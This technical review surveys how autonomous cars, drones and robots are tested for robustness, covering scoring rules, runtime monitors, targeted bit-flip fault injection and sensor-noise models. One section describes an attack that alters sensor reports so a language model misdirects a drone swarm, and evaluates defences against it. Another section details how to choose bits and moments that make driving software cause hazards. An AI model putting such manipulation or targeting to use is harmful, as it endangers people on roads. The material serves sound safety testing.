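Pass-or-fail scoring leaves out harm that doesn't make the mission fail. Wan and colleagues added random noise to the depth readings of a simulated drone's camera, with no other disturbance. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1 m, the success rate fell only from 100% to 95%, but the average flight took 25% longer and used 29% more energy. At 2 m, 82% of flights still succeeded, but the average flight time rose from 124.3 to 261.7 seconds. The noise made clear paths look blocked, so the drone kept planning new routes.

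Driving benchmarks often combine progress and infractions in a single driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty between 0 and 1. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a version in which each infraction multiplies the score by a factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48.

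*Safety2Drive* (2025) uses a different penalty:

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is the weight of each one, for example 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The same car scores 80 / 1.7, or about 47.

The two versions almost agree after one collision but diverge after several. Take a car that hits another vehicle once in every fifth of its route:

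| Route completed | Collisions so far | Score with multiplied factors | Score with the *Safety2Drive* penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

With multiplied factors, the car scores best by stopping after 40% of the route, whereas with the *Safety2Drive* penalty it scores best by finishing the route, even though it hits five vehicles. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the public CARLA leaderboard dropped multiplied factors in version 2.1 to give systems a strong incentive to finish the route. No system had scored above 6.8 out of 100 in version 2.0.

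A score that rewards route completion can also reward bad driving. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving network, trained only on successful drives, that often kept accelerating after a collision. This would be dangerous on a real road, but it sometimes raised the score in the CARLA simulator because the car got free and completed more of its route.

Scores for the same software can also differ between protocols. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives two Bench2Drive scores for the driving model Hydra-NeXt, 65.89 and 73.86. The lower score includes penalties for driving too slowly, while the higher one comes from a protocol that measures speed separately and relaxes the time limit. If one paper's score with disturbances is eight points lower than another paper's score without them, the scoring protocol could account for the whole difference.

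### Rules that give a margin

Engineers can also write the success rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true over time. A rule for the delivery robot might have two conditions:

- At every moment of the trip, the robot is at least 0.3 m from every obstacle.
- At some moment in the first 600 seconds, the robot is within 2 m of the customer's door.

Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities, turns such a rule into a number. A condition that must hold at every moment gets the value from its worst moment, and a condition that must hold at some moment gets the value from its best one. When both conditions must hold, the lower value counts. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t, and g(t) the distance to the door, the margin is

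margin = min { lowest value of d(t) − 0.3, highest value of 2 − g(t) up to 600 s }.

A run succeeds if its margin is positive and fails if it is negative. If the robot passes 0.45 m from a bicycle and stops 0.5 m from the door, the two values are 0.15 m and 1.5 m, and the margin is the smaller, 0.15 m. A robot that passes 0.31 m from the bicycle also succeeds, but with a margin of only 0.01 m.

The margin also measures how badly a run failed. If a robot moving at 2 m/s would come within range of the door one second late, it is 4 m away when time runs out and fails by 2 m. A robot that breaks down halfway fails by 498 m. The margin also helps in searching for a worst case, because it shows which passing runs came closest to failing.

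However, the number depends on the units. If the engineers add a speed limit, the formula compares metres with metres per second, and they have to decide how much speed counts the same as a metre of clearance. The margin also reflects only the worst moment, so a robot that passes 0.31 m from an obstacle once gets the same margin as one that does so fifty times.

### Safe driving on a failed mission

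A vehicle can drive safely throughout and still have no chance of completing its mission. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway along its route after 250 seconds when a faulty command sends it on a detour that adds 300 m. Once it commits to the detour, it has 800 m to go, which takes 400 seconds, but only 350 seconds left, so it can't arrive on time even if it avoids every obstacle.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested failures of this kind in a motorway simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fixed budget. The researchers corrupted only high-level commands, for example to make the car skip a checkpoint, and included no sensor noise or attacker.

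The researchers compared several runtime monitors, programs that check a vehicle's commands while it drives and can override them. Some checked only safety, defined by minimums for the distance to a collision, the time to a collision and the room left at the edge of the road. Their new monitor also checked the mission. It predicted where each command would lead over the next few steps and, if the prediction broke a safety or mission limit, made the car keep its lane and slow down instead.

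Each method was tested in 108 driving runs with faults. Mission success was 44% without a monitor and between 40% and 48% with the monitors that checked only vehicle safety, none of which detected an infeasible mission. The new monitor raised success to 73%, and looking ahead was essential to that gain. A monitor that checked the mission rules only at the current moment detected some of the problems, but often too late, and success stayed at 44%.

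The researchers triggered the faults close to checkpoints and other places where they could do the most harm, so the 44% doesn't estimate the effect of a typical command fault. Even in fault-free runs, success with the new monitor ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on how far ahead the monitor looked, so some of the remaining failures may have had nothing to do with the injected faults. A mission check also doesn't replace a safety check, since 24 of the 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed for the new monitor involved a breach of vehicle safety.

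### Attack success and mission harm

Tests with adversarial inputs often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. This rate can fall while the harm to the mission grows.

In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors. A language model reads a report on each sensor's waiting data, battery and radio link, then decides which sensor each drone should visit next. An attacker changes the reports so that urgent sensors look unimportant and others look urgent. Every run, with or without an attack, included small random measurement errors but no hardware faults.

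The researchers divided each mission into 30 time slots and counted the attack as successful in a slot if all three drones went exactly where the attacker wanted. They measured harm by the number of data packets lost because a sensor's memory overflowed or a transmission failed. The mission-cost ratio is this loss divided by the loss without an attack or a defence. The results are averages over 30 matched runs for each condition.

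| Condition | Attack success rate | Mission-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | – | 1.00 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.066 | 3.13 |
| Attack, altered reports rejected | 0.001 | 5.61 |
| Attack, altered reports rejected, backup scheduler | 0.002 | 2.24 |
| Attack, limit on how long a sensor can go without a visit | 0.069 | 2.33 |

Rejecting the altered reports almost completely ended the attacker's control, but the mission lost more data than it did without a defence. The system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted. Because the attack was continuous, the replacement became increasingly outdated, and the language model sent the drones to sensors based on where visits had been needed much earlier. Adding a simple backup scheduler, which ignores the current reports and favours sensors that have waited longest with the most data, reduced the ratio to 2.24.

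The limit on waiting times detected no attacks and left the attack success rate almost unchanged, but it reduced the loss by preventing the worst neglect.

The definition of attack success explains part of the gap. An attack that diverts two of the three drones counts as failed for that slot, even though it harms the mission. The large performance loss from rejecting reports also depends on what replaces them. Homaei and colleagues tested only old reports as replacements and suggest that estimates calculated from the drones' known flight paths might work better.

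### Systems with different baselines

Two systems may have different success rates without disturbances, so testers comparing their robustness also have to choose between an absolute and a relative measure. The absolute loss is the undisturbed success rate minus the disturbed rate, in percentage points. The relative measure is the disturbed rate divided by the undisturbed rate, which gives the share of success that the system retains.

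Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, report both for seven vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm in 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers used 22 types of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and misleading instructions, each at three strengths. Every disturbed run contained exactly one disturbance. They also checked whether each run was valid, separately from whether the robot succeeded, and found no invalid runs.

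| Model | Undisturbed success | Disturbed success | Points lost | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 35.67 | 62.06% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 45.33 | 52.29% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | 43.86 | 52.58% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | 39.32 | 50.23% |

AVA-VLA's success rate is one percentage point higher than CogACT's without disturbances and almost nine points lower with them. CogACT is more robust both in percentage points lost and in the share of its success retained. These two measures rank OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA differently. UniVLA loses fewer percentage points than OpenVLA-OFT but retains a smaller share of its success, because it started from a lower success rate, failing 21% of the undisturbed runs.

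Neither measure is enough without the success rates themselves. A robot whose success rate falls from 20% to 19% loses one percentage point and retains 95% of its success, but it still fails in 81% of its missions.

The averages also depend on the mix of disturbances. Chen and colleagues weighted all 22 types equally, and ten affect the camera images while only three affect the robot's commands. In a warehouse with good lighting and a slow network, delayed commands would matter more than they do in this average. At the strongest delay, the seven models retained between 15.7% and 44.5% of their undisturbed success.

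## Injecting hardware faults

A fault model is a description of what goes wrong in a part and how the injector imitates it. Most published tests of vehicles and drones use one of four fault models.

| Fault model | Possible cause | What the injector does |
|---|---|---|
| Transient bit flip | Radiation or low supply voltage | Inverts one or more bits at one moment |
| Stuck value | A defect that keeps producing the same error | Holds an output at one wrong value |
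| Lost or late message | An overloaded computer or a loose cable | Drops or delays data between two parts |
| Degraded actuator | A worn motor, a damaged propeller or a jammed servo | Weakens, freezes or stops the actuator |

A transient fault can have a lasting effect if it flips a bit in a neural network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The weights stay in memory for the whole drive, and the program reads them for every camera image without rewriting them, so one flipped bit can distort every later output until the program reloads the network. In a processor register, by contrast, the error lasts only until the program next writes to that register.

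Jha and colleagues simulated stuck values by corrupting the same output for 10 to 100 consecutive frames, or 1.3 to 13 seconds at their 7.5 frames per second. The dropped camera frames on the ADDT bench are an example of lost and late messages.

Actuator faults differ in severity. The survey *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) notes that a jammed servo can lock a control surface on a winged drone, while a faulty motor controller can shut down a rotor on a quadcopter. To simulate partial damage, testers usually multiply a motor's command or speed by a factor between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) cuts the speed of one simulated motor to between 80% and 90% of normal. Thrust grows with the square of the speed, so a motor at 80% speed produces 0.8² = 64% of its normal thrust.

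Readers need to know which quantity a fault factor multiplies. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) multiplies one motor's command by 0.496. That leaves about half the motor's thrust if the command sets thrust, but only about a quarter if it sets motor speed. In this paper, a landing counts as safe only if the drone touches down at no more than 0.35 m/s vertically and 0.25 m/s sideways, tilts no more than 12 degrees, and meets limits on rotation and position.

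The landing controller in that study receives the number of the failed motor and the severity of the fault, so the test covers landing but not fault detection. Checking motor speed alone can miss a fault, because a motor with a broken propeller can spin at the right speed and still produce too little thrust. The system in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) therefore compares each motor's reported speed with its commanded speed and also estimates the lost thrust.

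### Why the position of the bit matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its fraction is 0.5 and its stored exponent is 126. Flipping a single bit has these effects:

| Bit flipped | Resulting number |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
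| Lowest fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size, while flipping an exponent bit at least doubles or halves it. If an exponent flip makes the delivery robot's network multiply a camera reading by 2.6 × 10³⁸ instead of 0.75, the result can outweigh everything else the network calculates from that image.

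In closed-loop tests, too, bit flips in the exponent do more harm than flips in the fraction. Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) found this in simulated drone flights in *MAVFI*, where flips in the sign also did more harm than flips in the fraction. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues corrupted the weights of a driving network called Learning by Cheating. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the fraction. Random placement of the double and triple flips would explain this order, because two random flips among 32 bits hit the exponent at least once in 44% of cases, and three do so in 59%.

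### What error correction leaves behind

Many computers protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds check bits to each word of data so that any two valid words differ in at least four bits. After one bit flips, the stored word is one bit away from the correct word and at least three away from every other valid word, so the memory can restore it. After two flips, the stored word may be equally close to several valid words, so the memory can detect the error but can't correct it. Three flips can leave the stored word one bit away from a wrong valid word, and the memory then changes it to that word.

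Protected memory corrects single bit flips, so studies of it often inject double flips. Both flips must fall in the same protected word, because the memory corrects two flips in different words as two single errors. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that the graphics processors tested raise a system exception when they detect a double flip. In a car, that exception could crash the driving program instead of letting it continue with a wrong weight. A double flip stays in use only if the memory has no working protection or the system continues despite the exception.

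ECC also does not protect against faults in the circuits that do the calculations. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed graphics processors to a neutron beam while the processors ran image-recognition networks on stored pictures. For three networks, switching ECC on reduced silent errors, which change the output without warning, by only 14% to 22%. It did not reduce the errors that changed which objects the network recognised.

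The beam tests also showed that the usual fault model, a single bit flip, misses faults that corrupt many calculations at once. A graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32, so a particle striking a shared control circuit can corrupt the whole group. The researchers imitated such faults in software, mixed them with single flips and injected them into YOLOv3, an object detector. With this mix, the share of faults that changed what the network detected was close to the share in the beam tests. That share was 3.53 times higher than with single flips alone for 16-bit numbers, and 8.66 times higher for 32-bit numbers. Injecting only single flips can therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

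### Place, time and duration

Once testers have a fault model, they must choose where to inject the fault, when, and for how long. For one simulated drive with Baidu's software, Jha and colleagues had 41 types of fault, each setting one output to a particular wrong value, and 2,400 frames in which to inject them. That makes 98,400 possible tests even if every fault lasts a single frame. At nine minutes per drive, running them all would take 615 days.

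Memory faults offer even more choices. Supercombo, the neural network in the driver assistance system OpenPilot, has about 5.8 million weights. There are 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in one of them. (Schmedding and colleagues give 5.77 billion, a figure that counts each pair in both orders.)

The simplest method is to draw faults at random, with every place and moment equally likely. This gives a fair estimate of how often a fault from the list does harm, but most runs show no effect. Jha and colleagues flipped random bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 drives with NVIDIA's software. In about 91% of the drives, the flip neither changed a driving command nor stopped the program. In 1.9% it silently changed a command, but none of these changes led to a hazard. In 7.35% the software crashed or froze. The researchers expected a car's backup systems to handle these failures but did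 not test this.

The effect of longer faults depended heavily on which output they corrupted. Jha and colleagues counted how often corrupting each output moved the car outside the range seen in fault-free runs, either closer to an obstacle or further from the centre of its lane. With Baidu's software, this happened in 46% of runs when the steering angle was corrupted, 43% for the lane type, 10% for the obstacle type and 7% for the throttle. Wrong lane and obstacle types affected NVIDIA's software less, partly because it used a separate network to detect free road.

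How long a fault lasted also mattered. Randomly timed faults that lasted one frame caused no hazards, but some faults that held an output at a wrong value for 10 to 100 frames did.

### Random flips in drone flights

Random faults can still do measurable harm. Hsiao and colleagues flipped one random bit per flight in the results of a simulated drone's calculations, with no other disturbance. In each of four environments, they ran 100 fault-free flights and 300 flights with a flipped bit, 100 each for perception, planning and control. They then repeated the 300 flights with a program that detects and repairs errors.

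| Environment | Golden runs | One flip | One flip, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, without obstacles | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Factory | 100.0% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| Dense obstacles | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.7% |

The success rate fell by 2.7 percentage points on the farm and by 9.7 points among dense obstacles, where a detour is more likely to end in a collision. Some successful flights also took longer, up to 93% longer among dense obstacles.

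Hsiao and colleagues counted failed missions, whereas Jha and colleagues counted only safety hazards, so these large effects are not directly comparable with Jha and colleagues' 2,400 drives without a hazard. An error in the drone's planned path also lasts longer than one in a command that the car's software soon recalculates.

The repair program uses a small neural network trained on fault-free flights. It monitors the sign and exponent bits of the values that pass between the stages, and when they change unusually, it makes the drone recalculate its control commands. This works because the bit flip happened only once, so it doesn't affect the second calculation. Recalculating would not fix a flipped bit in a weight stored in memory, because the second calculation would use the same wrong weight.

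### Predicting which faults will matter

Guided injection uses information about the system to choose faults that are likely to do harm. Jha and colleagues called their version Bayesian fault injection, because it relies on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The links follow the structure of the driving software, from the objects it has detected to the planned commands, the controller's output and the car's motion. The researchers estimated the probabilities from fault-free drives and from drives with random faults. The method then works in five steps:

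1. Drive each scenario without a fault and record the software's variables at every frame.
2. Choose a frame and a type of fault, and set the affected variable in the Bayesian network to its wrong value.
3. Calculate the car's most likely speed, heading and position one step later.
4. Calculate the safety margin from these values. If the margin was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it, add the fault to a list.
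5. Simulate every fault on the list, one per drive.

In symbols, the list contains each fault f for which

δ > 0 and δ_do(f) ≤ 0,

where δ is the safety margin in the golden run and δ_do(f) is the predicted margin with the fault. The "do" means that the tester forces the value from outside, which cuts the variable's links to its normal causes. If a fault sets the throttle to maximum, the model must not conclude that the planner asked for full throttle because the road was clear.

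The researchers applied the method to Baidu's software in three scenarios, with 295,200 possible faults in total. The method listed 561 of these as critical, and 460 of those caused a hazard when simulated. The 460 were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Critical moments included the first detection of a pedestrian and the start of braking. The method found no critical faults in the scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane.

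If those 460 were the only harmful faults, a tester picking faults at random from the full list would find one about every 640 drives, or every four days. There may be more, because the researchers simulated only the faults the model selected and could not count any harmful ones it missed.

Testing every fault in all three scenarios would take about five years. The method takes about two and a half days, including simulation, which makes it about 760 times faster. The paper reports a speedup of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. The 615 days cover only one scenario, while the four hours cover prediction for all three and leave out the 54 hours spent simulating the 561 faults.

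### Choosing bits and moments together

The Bayesian method corrupts named variables, such as the throttle. A network's weights have no such obvious meaning, so Schmedding and colleagues ranked them with an importance score:

I(w) = (g × w)².

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the network's prediction error changes as the weight changes. The product g × w approximates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero, and squaring it removes the sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.0004. By this score, the first weight is 25 times as important, although its gradient is a tenth as large.

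In OpenPilot, 2.6% of random double bit flips led to a hazard, compared with 22.7% of double flips in the 50 highest-scoring weights. Few of these hazards became accidents, because OpenPilot often hands control back to the driver when its safety checks detect a problem.

A high score shows that a weight matters for accuracy in general, but not whether corrupting it will make the car speed up or swerve. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* adds a search for particular bits and a rule for when to flip them. The resulting tool, STAFI, starts with the 100 highest-scoring weights in Supercombo. It flips one candidate bit at a time, runs the network on recorded driving and measures how far the predicted path moves in a chosen direction. The score of a bit is

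S = path value after the flip − path value before it.

The path value is the predicted distance ahead for unintended acceleration and the sideways position for steering faults. STAFI keeps the flip with the highest score, then repeats the search for the second bit. Because flips in the low-order bits rarely mattered, the search covers only the upper 16 bits of each weight, or about 1,600 candidates per round. The search is fast, but because it picks one bit at a time, it can miss pairs that do little harm separately but a lot together. As described, it also doesn't require both flips to be in the same memory word, so working ECC might correct some of the pairs it finds.

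STAFI decides when to inject a fault based on what the car is doing. It injects an acceleration fault when the car is catching up with the vehicle ahead and the headway, the distance divided by the car's speed, falls below a threshold such as 2.5 seconds. In the tests, the car started 50 m behind another vehicle at 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a headway of 3.2 seconds. At that speed, the headway would reach 2.5 seconds when the gap closed to 39 m. STAFI injects a steering fault when the car is moving fast enough and is close to the lane boundary on the side the fault steers it toward.

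The researchers tested five fault types: acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration combined with steering in either direction. They ran each one 20 times in each of four traffic scenarios, for a total of 400 closed-loop runs. The flips were the only disturbance they added. The paper's "forward-collision hazard" means an unsafe following distance, so the table lists actual collisions separately.

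| Bits flipped | Moment | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random | Random | 0.50% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| In the 20 highest-scoring weights | Random | 3.00% | 1.00% | 3.00% | 0.00% |
| In the 20 highest-scoring weights | Chosen | 1.50% | 1.00% | 1.50% | 0.00% |
| Found by STAFI | Random | 31.00% | 68.00% | 21.50% | 59.00% |
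| Found by STAFI | Chosen | 42.25% | 76.00% | 24.50% | 61.00% |

Lane departures occurred in 1% of runs both without faults and with faults in random bits, so the random faults showed no evidence of harm. Injecting faults using the bits and timing selected by STAFI raised the rate to 76%. The first hazard occurred an average of 3.64 seconds after injection, which would give a supervising driver little time to react.

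The percentages also depend on the mix of faults. All the steering-right faults made the car leave its lane, compared with 32.5% of the pure acceleration faults. Four of the five fault types included steering, so a campaign with a larger share of pure acceleration faults would have produced fewer lane departures.

### What the factor of 29.56 measures

The paper states that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the strongest alternative. The number comes from adding the two hazard rates in the last row of the table and dividing by the same sum for random moments and the 20 highest-scoring weights:

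(42.25 + 76.00) / (3.00 + 1.00) = 118.25 / 4.00 = 29.56.

The factor is a ratio of summed hazard rates, not of the number of faults found. A run with both hazards counts twice, so the sum can exceed 100%. The denominator is very small, and a quarter of it is the 1% lane-departure rate without a fault. Subtracting that 1% from both sums raises the factor to 39.

Most of the gain came from the choice of bits. With random timing, STAFI's bits gave a sum of 99.00, or 24.75 times the alternative's 4.00. Choosing the moment as well multiplied the sum by 1.19. Timing may matter more than that, because the "random" moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and approaching the vehicle ahead. However, for flips in the 20 highest-scoring weights, the timing rule halved the rate of unsafe following distances.

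The alternatives were also weak, because they flipped only sign bits, whereas STAFI could flip exponent bits too. This may explain why flips in the 50 highest-scoring weights caused no unsafe following distances and only the usual 1% of lane departures in this study, while Schmedding and colleagues had measured 7.9% and 16.3%. The two studies also used different driving scenarios. A fairer test of STAFI's search would compare it with random flips in the exponent bits of the same weights.

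STAFI's results apply at least partly to more than one version of OpenPilot. In a smaller test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, acceleration faults led to unsafe following distances in 35% of runs and lane departures in 50%. Neither hazard occurred in runs without a fault.

### From severity to frequency

STAFI's 76% figure is the chance of a lane departure after selected bits flip at a selected moment, so it measures the severity of those faults. To estimate how often accidental flips cause harm on the road, engineers also need to know how often such flips occur and which bits they hit.

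Beam tests can supply part of that information. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used neutron beams so intense that their experiments represent more than 380,000 years of normal operation at ground level. Engineers can scale the measured error rate down to natural radiation levels and combine it with the results of random injection.

Suppose that an uncorrected double flip strikes one of OpenPilot's weights once in ten million hours of driving (an invented rate). If 2.6% of such flips lead to a hazard, as in Schmedding and colleagues' random tests, they cause one hazard in about 385 million hours. Using STAFI's 76% instead would give one in 13 million hours, but this assumes that radiation always hits the bits that STAFI's search selected, at the moment when flipping them does the most harm.

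## Modelling sensor noise and sensor failure

Sensor noise makes a measurement inaccurate, and a sensor failure leaves the onboard computer with no usable measurement. Engineers usually imitate either one by altering the readings before they reach the driving software, so they need a formula for the alteration.

In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t and z(t) is the reading. The examples use the delivery robot's lidar.

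| Model | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | z(t) = x(t) + e(t), with a new random error e(t) each time | Distances to a wall vary by several centimetres |
| Constant bias | z(t) = x(t) + b | Every distance is 5 cm too long |
| Drift | z(t) = x(t) + r × t | The error grows by 1 cm a minute as the lidar warms up |
| Dropout | No z(t) | A cable works loose |
| Delay | z(t) = x(t − d) | Readings arrive 0.2 s late |
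| Misalignment | z(t) = R × x(t) + m, where x is a position, R a rotation and m a shift | A knock turns the lidar by two degrees |

At 2 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s makes an obstacle 3 m ahead appear to be 3.4 m away. With a two-degree rotation, an object 10 m away appears to move 35 cm sideways, and nearer objects move less. A shift moves everything by the same amount.

To simulate a dropout, the tester also has to decide what the software receives in place of the missing data. The toolkit described in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) repeats the last good image for a camera, but supplies an empty set of points for a lidar. If the robot's software doesn't recognise the empty set as a failure, it may treat the pavement as clear.

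### What averaging removes

Suppose the robot stands still in front of a wall. Its lidar has random scatter with a standard deviation of 10 cm and a constant bias of 5 cm. If the random errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the scatter by √n, so 100 readings give

scatter: 10 / √100 = 1 cm

bias: (100 × 5) / 100 = 5 cm.

The scatter is ten times smaller, but the bias hasn't changed. Averaging a million readings would still leave an error of 5 cm. To find the bias, the robot needs a reference, such as a wall at a known distance.

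Averaging 100 readings takes ten seconds, during which a moving robot would travel 20 m. A Kalman filter also works while the robot moves because it predicts the robot's motion, but like averaging, it can't remove a constant bias unless other information reveals that bias.

Bias does even more harm when the software adds readings up. A gyroscope measures how fast the robot is turning, and the software sums these rates over time to get a heading. Over 100 seconds, at ten readings a second, independent scatter of 0.1 degrees per second produces a typical heading error of about 0.3 degrees because most of the errors cancel. A bias of the same size produces a 10-degree error.

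### Errors that are not independent

Real sensor errors often persist from one reading to the next. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos et al., 2025) points out that the bias of an inertial sensor drifts over time, and that buildings block and reflect satellite signals, which occasionally causes large position errors.

Suppose the lidar's scatter is still 10 cm, but neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9, errors two readings apart 0.9², and so on. Averaging 100 readings now reduces the scatter only to about 4.1 cm, which is no better than averaging six independent readings. A filter that assumes independence would calculate the remaining scatter as 1 cm and give too much weight to its estimate. Slowly changing errors are also hard to filter out because they resemble real movement.

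Errors can also be correlated between sensors. Averaging two sensors that each have 10 cm of scatter reduces the scatter to 7.1 cm if their errors are independent, but only to 9.5 cm if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Comparing the two sensors also becomes less useful, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction and therefore agree.

A test that adds new random errors to every reading can make the software look more robust than it is. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit keeps a crack or a patch of dirt in the same place throughout a series of images, and changes the pattern between images only for short-lived effects.

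### Missed detections and failed missions

Correlation also helps explain why a drop in detection accuracy doesn't translate directly into failed missions. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m in front of the delivery robot, which needs 1 m to stop. The robot has one second, or ten camera images, to detect her, and one detection is enough to make it brake.

Suppose a robot takes ten images as it approaches a person, and hits her only if its software misses her in all ten. If the software misses her in 20% of images, independently each time, the chance of a collision is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if mud on the lens hides her for the whole approach on one trip in five, the robot hits her on one trip in five. A detection test would show 80% accuracy in both cases.

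### Weather depends on the scene

Fog isn't a fixed amount of scatter, because it affects distant objects more than near ones. In Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, the share of a lidar signal that survives the trip to an object at distance r and back is

exp(−2βr),

where β measures the density of the fog. Visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, is 3.912/β. With a visibility of 39 m, β is 0.1 per metre, so 13.5% of the signal survives from an object 10 m away but only 0.25% from one 30 m away. The toolkit deletes every lidar point beyond the visibility distance. Possenti and colleagues use this cut-off to set the severity of the fog and don't claim that it predicts a real lidar's range.

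Rain on a lens needs a different model. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, draw random streaks across the image and change each pixel under a streak to

new brightness = T × old brightness + (1 − T) × random value,

where T is the transparency of the water. If T is 0.7, a pixel of brightness 200 mixed with a random value of 50 becomes 155. The same streak may do no harm over the sky but hide a distant pedestrian.

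### What a severity level means

Possenti and colleagues sort camera, lidar and radar faults by cause, and their toolkit has 94 routines that imitate them. They use "fault" broadly, so fog counts as one even when the sensor works as designed.

| Category | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog | 13 | 10 | 11 |
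| Calibration | Sensor knocked out of position | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Late or lost data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The toolkit applies at most one routine to each frame, although a synergistic routine combines two causes. The toolkit alters recorded data, so its output can test perception software but can't show how a vehicle would react.

Faults that can vary in strength have four levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. For delays, these levels are 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames. The camera and lidar record ten frames a second and the radar four, so an extreme delay lasts 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar but two seconds for the radar. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot would travel 1.6 m during the shorter delay and 4 m during the longer one.

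Some other levels also follow physical relations. For example, if half the elements of a radar antenna fail, the toolkit reduces its gain by 6 decibels. But the developers chose many of the levels themselves, making each one stronger than the last, so a "severe" crack and "severe" fog need not be equally harmful or common.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) presents MuViS-C, a benchmark for programs that estimate something hard to measure, such as a racing car's sideways speed, from other sensor readings. It applies ten types of error, each at 20 levels set on a statistical scale. At the highest level, a bias shifts the input by three standard deviations of its normal variation. MuViS-C disturbs one input at a time, unlike MSC-Bench, a driving benchmark that can corrupt several sensors simultaneously.

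This puts every input on the same scale, but the physical size of one unit depends on how much the input normally varies. If the delivery robot's speed normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and its motor temperature has a standard deviation of 8 °C, the highest bias is 1.5 m/s for the speed sensor and 24 °C for the thermometer. A real thermometer's possible error depends on how it is built, not on how much the motor's temperature varies.

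The levels don't measure lost information either. A stuck sensor in MuViS-C reports a constant value, and a higher level only moves that value further from the average. Even at the lowest level, the reading contains no information about current conditions.

Brandt and colleagues tested six kinds of model on nine datasets. Under at least one disturbance, each model did worse than a program that always guesses the average from the training data. Models built from many decision trees were among the most robust, but the rankings varied by dataset. Three training methods made one of the neural networks more robust but less accurate on undisturbed data. The tests measured only errors in the models' estimates, and no vehicle acted on those estimates.

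For a physical calibration, Matos and colleagues used datasheets and published measurements of real sensors to decide how much noise is normal, then defined severe noise as anything well above that. For lidar, they treated errors of up to 2% of the distance as normal and errors of 2% to 10% as severe. At 10 m, severe noise therefore means an error of 20 cm to 1 m, which engineers can compare with measurements from their own lidar.

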